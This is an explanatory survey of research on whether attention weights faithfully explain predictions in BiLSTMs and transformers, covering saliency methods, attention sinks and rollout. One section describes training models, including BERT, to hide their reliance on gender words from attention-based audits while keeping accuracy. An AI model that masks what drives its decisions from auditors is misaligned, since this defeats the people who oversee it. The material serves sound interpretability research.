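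None of these experiments used BERT, which doesn't have to gather information at the end of a prompt. The most similar model tested was the encoder of mT5, which also attends in both directions. In that encoder, the feed-forward sublayers that mattered for the subject were spread across all 24 layers, so this evidence doesn't suggest that the last layer of such a model has a special role.

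## Do attention weights explain a model's predictions?

Attention weights are only a rough guide to which words a prediction depends on, and they can be badly misleading. The evidence comes mostly from experiments since 2019 on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Researchers still disagree about what it shows, largely because they use "explanation" in different senses. Methods that measure each word's influence more directly are usually better guides, but their results often conflict.

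### Networks with one weight per word

Most of the early experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. An attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states. For a yes-or-no task, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

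Here *h_t* is the hidden state of word *t*, *α_t* is its attention weight, *θ* is a learned vector, and *σ* turns the result into a probability.

This is a favourable case for attention as an explanation, because the model has exactly one weight per word, with no layers to choose or heads to average, and the weighted sum feeds directly into the prediction. But a recurrent network passes information along the text, so the hidden state of a word also contains information about other words.

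### Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with two such measures. The first, the gradient, is how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out, is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

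They trained models to classify film reviews, tweets, news and hospital notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared two rankings of the words in a text using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 therefore means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

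These are some of the mean correlations with attention. Ranges cover the different predicted classes:

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews, single sentences) | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
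| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its weights agreed with the gradient much better than the BiLSTM's did. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's weights agreed less because it mixes information across words. Each of its weights applies to a hidden state that may draw on the whole text, but a heat map shows that weight on a single word.

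Kendall's τ can exaggerate disagreement, because it counts every pair of words equally. Suppose one method gives five words scores of 0.60, 0.31, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.60, 0.31, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both give the same two words the highest scores, but they order three of the ten pairs differently, so τ is only 0.4.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness but reply that such noise should also lower the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out measures. Yet those two generally correlated better with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

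In a later study, *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five established importance methods in a BiLSTM and in DistilBERT, the compressed version of BERT. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), reports that they found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that agreement should not be a test of an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) reports that a 2022 follow-up by Neely and colleagues found that the methods correlated poorly, particularly in complex settings, and that similar explanations may still produce uncorrelated rankings.

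A low correlation thus shows that attention and the gradient differ, but not which of them is wrong. Jain and Wallace did not treat the gradient as ground truth. The contrast between the two kinds of network is harder to dismiss, since both were tested on the same data with the same measure. But to learn which words a model relies on, one has to change something and observe the effect on the prediction.

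### Can different weights give the same prediction?

Jain and Wallace tested whether a model would have predicted something else if it had attended to other words, as a heat map suggests. They shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times without changing the hidden states. In many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word originally had a large weight.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum.

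One example is a negative film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The original weights emphasise "waste", and the alternative weights emphasise "was". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

There were exceptions. When the model had recognised diabetes in a hospital note, changing the weights usually did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that clearly indicate the disease.

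Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that attention offers one explanation among several possible ones, so finding another doesn't prove the original false. They also argue that the weights can't be detached from the model that learned them. Jain and Wallace generated new weights separately for each text without retraining the model, so there is no guarantee that any trained model would produce them.

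The formula for the prediction shows why alternative weights are so easy to find. An average IMDB review has 179 words and therefore 179 weights. To leave the prediction unchanged, the new weights must add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the hidden states must have the same product with *θ* as before. These two conditions leave 177 weights free to vary, as long as none becomes negative. For example, if the hidden states of "waste" and "was" have the same product with *θ*, swapping their weights doesn't change the prediction. A BiLSTM can produce such states because it spreads information along the text.

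### Four tests of learned attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that respect the link between the weights and the model. They began by asking whether the model needs attention at all. They retrained the BiLSTM with equal weights on every word and compared the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Anaemia (hospital notes) | 93.8 | 89.9 |
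| IMDB | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| SST | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| AG News (world or business) | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 94.2 | 93.4 |

On the two news datasets, learned attention hardly helped. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped both from their other tests, writing that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The lack of benefit from attention may also explain the very low correlations that Jain and Wallace found on 20 Newsgroups.

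Next they trained the same network eight times from different random starting values to see how much attention varies without manipulation. The weights changed little on SST. For patients without diabetes, retraining alone produced very different weights, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less surprising. But the variation also raises a doubt about attention as an explanation. The eight models may have reached their answers in different ways, or the weights may have had little to do with the answers.

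For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The table also includes weights from the fourth test, in which they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while attending to different words. The F1 scores of the simpler network, in per cent, are:

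| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simpler network did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets.

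They trained the adversary to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the adversary's predictions differ from the original model's, and the second measures how far its attention differs. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention differ. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this method produces one set of parameters that has to work for all texts.

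Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary on each of the four datasets, with almost the same F1 as the original and an average divergence above 0.4. They concede that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a prediction. But they also show that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search greatly overstated how much the weights could change for a given change in the predictions.

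One of their IMDB adversaries had an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, yet scored 90.5%, slightly above the original BiLSTM. In the simpler network, the same weights scored only 70.0%. The adversary probably moved information about the review into the hidden states of uninformative words and then attended to those states. If so, its weights correctly show which hidden states it used, but they would mislead anyone who read them as weights on words.

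The transfer test therefore shows whether the attention weights are high on informative words. It doesn't show whether the model relies on those words, because a model can give a word high weight without relying on it, and the adversary could still be using informative words that have low weights.

### How much attention must one remove to change a decision?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They tested only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the rest of the model, and ignored how information from different words had mixed before that point. They removed a hidden state by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1.

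Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. Each task had five or ten possible labels. In the final attention layer, some models attended to individual words and others to whole sentences.

Removing the state with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the decision. In recurrent networks that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of texts, although they typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

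The most attended sentence may still have been important. As Serrano and Smith point out, several sentences may each show that a question is about sports. The model could use all of them and still give the same answer after losing one.

They therefore kept removing states, from the largest weight downwards, until the decision changed. If a different order changes the decision after fewer removals, the attention weights do not identify the smallest set of states that the decision depends on. One alternative order ranked the states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of all texts.

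The reason is visible in the mathematics. If *g* is the gradient of the decision with respect to the weighted sum, then the gradient with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \alpha_t} = g \cdot h_t$$

The quantity *g · h_t* measures how much the hidden state would push the decision per unit of attention weight, which the weight alone does not show. Multiplying it by the weight gives *α_t (g · h_t)*, an estimate of the state's contribution. Ranking by this product often required slightly fewer removals still.

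In networks that attended to words, the decision often changed only after a large fraction of the states were removed. An explanation that requires hundreds of input words is of little use to a reader, even if it is accurate.

In networks that did not mix words before the attention layer, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. Jain and Wallace's simpler network had shown the same pattern. Together, the two studies are good evidence that mixing before the attention layer is a main cause of misleading weights.

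### Training a model to hide what it uses

Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, changed the attention weights of models that had already been trained. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead trained models to produce misleading weights themselves, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about detached weights doesn't apply.

They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

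$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t} \alpha_t m_t\right)$$

Here *m_t* is 1 for the chosen words and 0 for all others. The penalty is 0.69λ if the chosen words receive half the attention and 0.01λ if they receive 1%.

In one task, the model had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues made the data even more unbalanced than it was, so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians women. In another, it had to give the person's gender. A third added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia to a film review, and the model had to judge the review while hiding its attention to it. The table gives accuracy and the share of attention on the chosen words, both in per cent:

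| Task and model | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Surgeon or physician, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | below 0.001 |
| Film review, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | below 0.01 |
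| Film review, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |

In the first four rows, the models kept their accuracy with almost no visible attention to the words they needed. The BiLSTM on film reviews is an exception, since it lost most of its advantage over guessing.

For BERT, these figures are means over heads, but an auditor might inspect each head separately. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also penalised the maximum over heads. In the surgeon task, the largest share of attention that any head placed on the gender words fell from 99.7% with ordinary training to below 0.001% with this penalty, with almost no loss of accuracy.

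Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which the simpler models stayed accurate while giving gender words little attention. The BiLSTM passes information to neighbouring words before the attention layer, so it still got more than 99% of the genders right when its remaining attention to gender words was set to exactly zero. A model that doesn't pass information between words fell to about 50% in the same test. It had learned to lengthen the gender words' vectors, which compensates for small weights. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on the original vector.

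They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention, although the model still relied on gender. The students rated how well the highlights captured the model's reasons at 3.00 out of 4 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for the manipulated attention.

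With ordinary training, the weights did reveal the gender words, so these results don't show that attention hides such words without being trained to. But an auditor who sees little attention on "she" can't conclude that the model ignored gender without also knowing how the developer trained it.

### Why not measure importance directly?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In most of the papers in the dispute, the goal is to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user seems to be a developer who needs a faithful answer. Researchers had already designed input saliency methods to find such words.

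The simplest attribution methods use gradients. Suppose a model's output is 3*x₁* + *x₂*, where *x₁* = 0.1 and *x₂* = 2. The gradient is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the output is more sensitive to the first. But multiplying each gradient by its input gives that input's contribution to the output, which is only 0.3 for the first and 2 for the second.

A gradient can be close to zero when a model is already very confident, even for an important word. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient at several steps between a blank input and the actual text. Occlusion erases a word and measures the change in the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the layers until every word has a share.

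Saliency methods, such as gradients, usually cover the whole path from the words to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes one step along it. Attention takes only slightly less compute, because a gradient needs just one extra backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead.

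Lopardo and colleagues support this position with a mathematical analysis of a small transformer with one attention layer, *K* heads and a linear output. Its prediction is a sum over heads and words:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \alpha^{(i)}_t \left(W^{(i)} v^{(i)}_t\right)$$

The term in brackets is what the value vector of word *t* adds to the output for each unit of attention in head *i*. It can be positive or negative. An explanation that averages the attention weights over the heads leaves this term out. In an invented example with one head, the difference looks like this:

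| Word | Attention weight | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.50 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| questionable | 0.40 | −2.0 | −0.80 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In a real example from Lopardo and colleagues, the word "questionable" made the prediction negative, but both the mean and the maximum of attention over the heads ranked "popular" as the most important word in the text. None of the other methods they tried ranked it first. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only gradient times input and LIME identified its effect as negative. LIME removes random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the results.

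They also derive exact formulas for what the gradient and LIME measure in this model, and conclude that both are more informative than attention weights alone. The proof concerns a far simpler network than BERT, without a stack of layers. But since this network has no layer before the attention layer in which words could mix, the proof does show that mixing isn't the only reason attention weights can be poor explanations.

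Saliency methods also have weaknesses. Erasing a word may produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the word was important. Bastings and Filippova add that a list of scores, one per word, can't fully explain a model in which words interact. Neely and colleagues found that the methods often disagree, so anyone who uses saliency instead of attention still has to choose a method and test it on the model in question.

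Bibal and colleagues give a modest reason for studying attention anyway. Models learn attention weights to perform well, so it would be convenient if the weights could also serve as explanations without a separate tool.

### How the answer depends on the definition

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want a faithful explanation, one that identifies which words are responsible for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that, under this definition, it is a problem if very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. They argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the alternative weights don't matter, and the right test is to ask people whether they find the explanation plausible.

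Evidence is mixed on whether attention weights make sense to people. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges agreed closely on whether the three most attended words were relevant to a prediction, and they take this as a sign that attention can be plausible. But they also describe a study of recurrent networks in which punctuation received significant attention on several datasets. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention helps people understand a model and concluded that it can't serve as an explanation. The students in Pruthi and colleagues' study found the manipulated weights fairly convincing, so human approval can't establish faithfulness.

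Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement about faithfulness to unstated assumptions. One is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. They associate Jain and Wallace's experiment with this assumption, under which two very different heat maps for the same decision on the same text can't both describe the reasoning accurately. Another assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies on this one because it is a second model that imitates the first.

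Both assumptions are doubtful. Two networks can reach the same answers by different routes, and the IMDB adversary probably did. If so, its attention weights are weak evidence about the original model. Since no experiment in the dispute had an independent record of how a model reached its answer, Bibal and colleagues conclude that how to evaluate faithfulness is still an open question.

How well attention weights explain a prediction also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that when a recurrent network classifies a single text, its attention layer works much like a gate that lets more or less of each hidden state through, and changing the weights has little effect. In translation, or when the model compares two texts, changing the weights makes the results much worse, and attention agrees better with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace's results come largely from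 single-text classification, where attention matters least.

Even in translation, attention weights can be a misleading explanation of a model's predictions. Pruthi and colleagues trained an English-German model to avoid attending to the English word that corresponds to each German word. The share of attention on these words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but translation quality fell only from 24.4 to 23.7 BLEU.

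### Removing the most attended sentences from legal cases

In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (December 2025), Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues applied the removal test to a model they trained to predict which laws are relevant to a court case. The model turns each sentence of the case into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT for comparing sentences. For each law, three attention heads then weigh the sentences. The explanation consists of the sentence each head attends to most, so it is one to three sentences long.

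For a prediction about theft from a building, for example, the model selected the sentence in which the complainant finds the storeroom open and the machinery missing. Pawar and colleagues tested such explanations by removing the selected sentences to see whether the prediction changed, and by giving the model only those sentences to see whether it made the same prediction.

| Cases | Predictions | Changed without the selected sentences | Unchanged with only the selected sentences |
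|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 sections of the penal code | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

Removing at most three sentences changed 43% of the predictions for the Indian cases, a large share given that these cases average 57 sentences. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the figure is lower for the European cases because they are longer and more repetitive. Serrano and Smith encountered the same redundancy.

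However, they report no comparison with randomly chosen sentences. This matters most for the last column, because the model has only ten articles to choose from and might predict a common one from almost any few sentences of a case. The 90.2% could then be due more to that tendency than to which sentences the attention weights picked out.

The design also favours attention as an explanation, because Sentence-BERT processes each sentence separately and information from different sentences doesn't mix before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith found attention most reliable in networks of this kind. The result is encouraging for similar systems, but it doesn't apply to the attention inside a large language model.

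Pawar and colleagues also had two language models, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, predict the laws and write out their reasons. The researchers themselves rated a sample of these reasons, giving average scores between 1.71 and 1.95 out of 2. The scores measure how convincing the reasons are, but the study did not test whether the models had relied on them.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

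The problem of mixing also applies to transformers and is probably worse there, because tokens mix again in every layer. Pruthi and colleagues warn that a small weight doesn't prove that the model ignored a word, and this applies to transformers too, since they tested it on BERT. Neely and colleagues found that importance methods disagree, including on a transformer.

Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights is harder to apply to transformers. The calculation with 177 free numbers works only if the attention layer feeds directly into a simple output. In a transformer, changing the weights in one layer changes the hidden states in all later layers, and therefore the attention weights there. However, there is some evidence from small transformers for a related claim. Lopardo and colleagues cite work in which ordinary training on sequences of matching brackets led to very different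 solutions, and a layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high.

The finding that equal weights do almost as well does not hold for every model. A BiLSTM can move information between words without attention, but a transformer can't. When Ramsauer and colleagues gave all tokens equal weights in one of BERT's last layers, its predictions became clearly worse. So the whole pattern of attention can be essential to a transformer even if no single weight explains a prediction.

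Tests that check whether a model's decision changes also need adapting. Serrano and Smith warn that in language modelling almost any removal might change the output, because there are so many possible next words. A better measure is how much the probability of the original answer falls. By this measure, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method AT2, which learns a number for each head, did better than the plain mean of all attention weights. Since both use the same attention weights, large models' attention contains information about what influenced an answer, but a plain average obscures part of it.

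## Why can a high attention weight have little effect?

A high attention weight can have little effect because a head's output also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies. This vector may be very short, and usually is when a head attends to a separator or to the first token. In the upper layers, the vector also mixes information from many tokens, so the weight applies to a position in the text rather than to the word there. In long texts, different weights can produce exactly the same output. Researchers have proposed a correction for each of these problems, but in tests on BERT-type models, the corrected measures agree only weakly or moderately with the effect of removing words.

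### Short vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write *f(x_j)* for the vector that a head passes on from token *j*, before the attention weight scales it. The head then adds this sum to the hidden state of token *i*:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The contribution of token *j* has length *α_ij* ‖*f(x_j)*‖. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, much less than the 0.5 contributed by a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Measuring these lengths is called norm-based analysis, after "norm", the mathematical term for a vector's length.

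Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had collected. Within a head, the lengths typically differ from their average by about 22%, which would seldom outweigh a large difference in attention weights. For some tokens, however, the length tends to fall as the weight rises. The table gives rank correlations between the two, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders:

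| Token | Correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The separator token therefore contributes little, although it receives more than half of the attention in BERT's middle layers. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that heads attend to it when the input contains nothing relevant to their function.

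Rarer words also tend to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, whereas attention weights hardly vary with word frequency (0.06). MAMA's search uses only the weights, so it could treat "was" and "born" as equally relevant even when "born" contributes more.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-English translation model and tried to match each English word to its German counterpart. They picked the German word with either the largest weight or the largest contribution, and compared the result with human annotations. In the best layer, the second, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Using contributions instead of weights reduced errors, but by much less than choosing the best layer did.

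The length of a token's contribution doesn't account for its direction. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 3, but they sum to zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### Attention sinks

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sinks" for tokens that attract large weights regardless of their meaning. They wanted to run language models on endless text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but this failed as soon as the first tokens were no longer stored.

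The failure shows up in perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text. Llama-2-13B, reading a book of 65,000 tokens, had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. When the book's first four tokens replaced four of those 1,024, perplexity fell to 5.40. With line breaks instead of the four original tokens, it was 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but which tokens they were made little difference.

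Xiao and colleagues attribute the high attention on the first tokens to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. The surplus attention has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are a convenient place because nearly every token in a GPT-type model can attend to them.

How common sinks are depends on the definition. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head if its average weight on the first token is above 0.3. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use a threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models:

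| Model | Threshold | Share of heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% |

Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in 91% of Llama 3 8B's heads even when the input was random tokens. They also found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the hidden state.

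Barbero and colleagues show how this works in one attention head of Gemma 7B, a Google model. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head has little effect when it attends to the start marker.

They argue that switching heads off helps models because too much attention would blur the differences between tokens. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma. The change spread to other tokens much more when they removed the start marker. Their theory also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and became common with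 longer texts.

The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns where surplus attention goes and the other why it might be useful to a model. There is also direct evidence that the softmax is responsible. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a task in which the model should react only to a trigger token. Replacing the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1 removed the sink without loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues similarly found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used such a function. However, the details differ between architectures, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces all sinks.

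A sink can be important even though it contributes little information. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to "born" and 0.04 to "was". Deleting the first token raises the other two weights to 0.60 and 0.40, ten times their previous size. The large weight on the first token had kept the other tokens' contributions small, which is why Llama-2 broke down without it.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, give each head a separate way to contribute little. They multiply the head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's hidden state. With the gate, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% averaged over layers, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. The models also performed slightly better.

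The attention weights of a gated model still don't measure contributions, even though they look cleaner. If the gate is 0.02, a weight of 0.9 has the same effect as a weight of 0.018 with the gate fully open.

### What a sink does to an average

In the next example, one head is mostly occupied with the first token, and the other reads the words:

| | First token | "was" | "born" |
|---|---|---|---|
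| Head A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Plain mean | 0.50 | 0.305 | 0.195 |
| Mean after dropping the first token and rescaling each head | none | 0.416 | 0.584 |

The plain mean ranks the first token highest. If one ignores that token, "was" ranks above "born" because head B determines their order. If one also rescales each head's remaining weights to add up to 1, head A has as much influence as head B, and "born" ranks above "was".

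Rescaling, a common way to clean up attention, doesn't always improve it. Here it multiplies head A's small weights by 20. If head A is switched off, its preference for "born" may be only noise and should have little influence on the average, as it does in the plain mean. Comparing the heads' contributions instead of their weights would show whether head A is switched off.

The same problem arises when averaging layers, as with the separator in BERT. Barbero and colleagues found that sinks are weaker in the middle layers of the Llama models than in the other layers.

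For MAMA, GPT-2 is more of a problem than BERT. In "Dylan was born in Minnesota", the first token is also the head entity. Vig and Belinkov found that the smallest GPT-2 gives, on average, 57% of its attention to the first token. If the search reads how strongly later words attend back to "Dylan", those weights would be large for almost any word in that position. A name in the middle of a sentence would not get this extra attention. BERT is less affected because its special markers absorb much of the surplus attention, although commas and full stops do too.

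### Mixed positions

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a token remains at its own position in BERT-base. They calculated how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each token's starting vector, as a share of its total response to all tokens. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12.

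The texts had 58 tokens on average, so 10.7% is still about six times an equal share. Much of the rest came from neighbouring words. But at 30% of positions in the last two layers, a token from another position had a larger share than the position's own token.

Mixing doesn't erase a word's identity. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's hidden states with a linear transformation. So "born" is still recognisable at its position in layer 12, although much of the information a head gets from that position may come from other words.

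### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back through the layers to the original tokens. Their method, attention rollout, first averages the heads of each layer. It then takes the mean of that matrix and the identity matrix, which stands for the residual connection, since every token also keeps its own vector. Finally, it multiplies the layers together. With *Ā* as a layer's averaged attention matrix and *I* as the identity matrix, the rollout *R* after layer ℓ is

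$$R_\ell = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right) R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

For example, suppose a model with two layers reads a text of two tokens. The rows of attention weights are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8) in the first layer, and both rows are (0.5, 0.5) in the second. Averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) for the first layer, and (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) for the second.

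In layer 2, the first token's new row has weights of 0.75 on its own position and 0.25 on the other. But after layer 1, its own position already contains 0.2 of the second token, and the other position contains 0.1 of the first. The first token's rollout is therefore 0.75 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.25 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.625, 0.375).

| Measure for the first token | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
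| Last layer alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Plain mean of the two layers | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Rollout | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Unlike a plain mean, rollout depends on the order of the layers. Swapping the two layers would change the rollout to (0.650, 0.350).

Rollout also includes attention that passes through other tokens. Suppose "born" attends only to "Dylan" in layer 1, and "Minnesota" attends only to itself in layer 1 and only to "born" in layer 2. The weight from "Minnesota" to "Dylan" is then 0 in the plain mean but 0.25 in the rollout, which includes the route through "born". The poor result for the mean of all layers in Wang and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence about rollout, which they did not test.

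Attention rollout greatly simplifies the model by assuming that attention and the residual connection always matter equally, and by leaving out the value vectors and the feed-forward part of each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change.

Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a small bidirectional transformer with six layers, which had to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with a blank and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared these effects with the attention from the start marker, whose last vector the model uses for its prediction. They also tried a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities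 of pipes and calculates how much could pass from each token to the marker. These are the mean rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow did far better than raw weights. But the raw weights of the first layer, where no mixing had yet taken place, did almost as well as either method. The improvement at the last layer was also much smaller on DistilBERT, a larger model that classified film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

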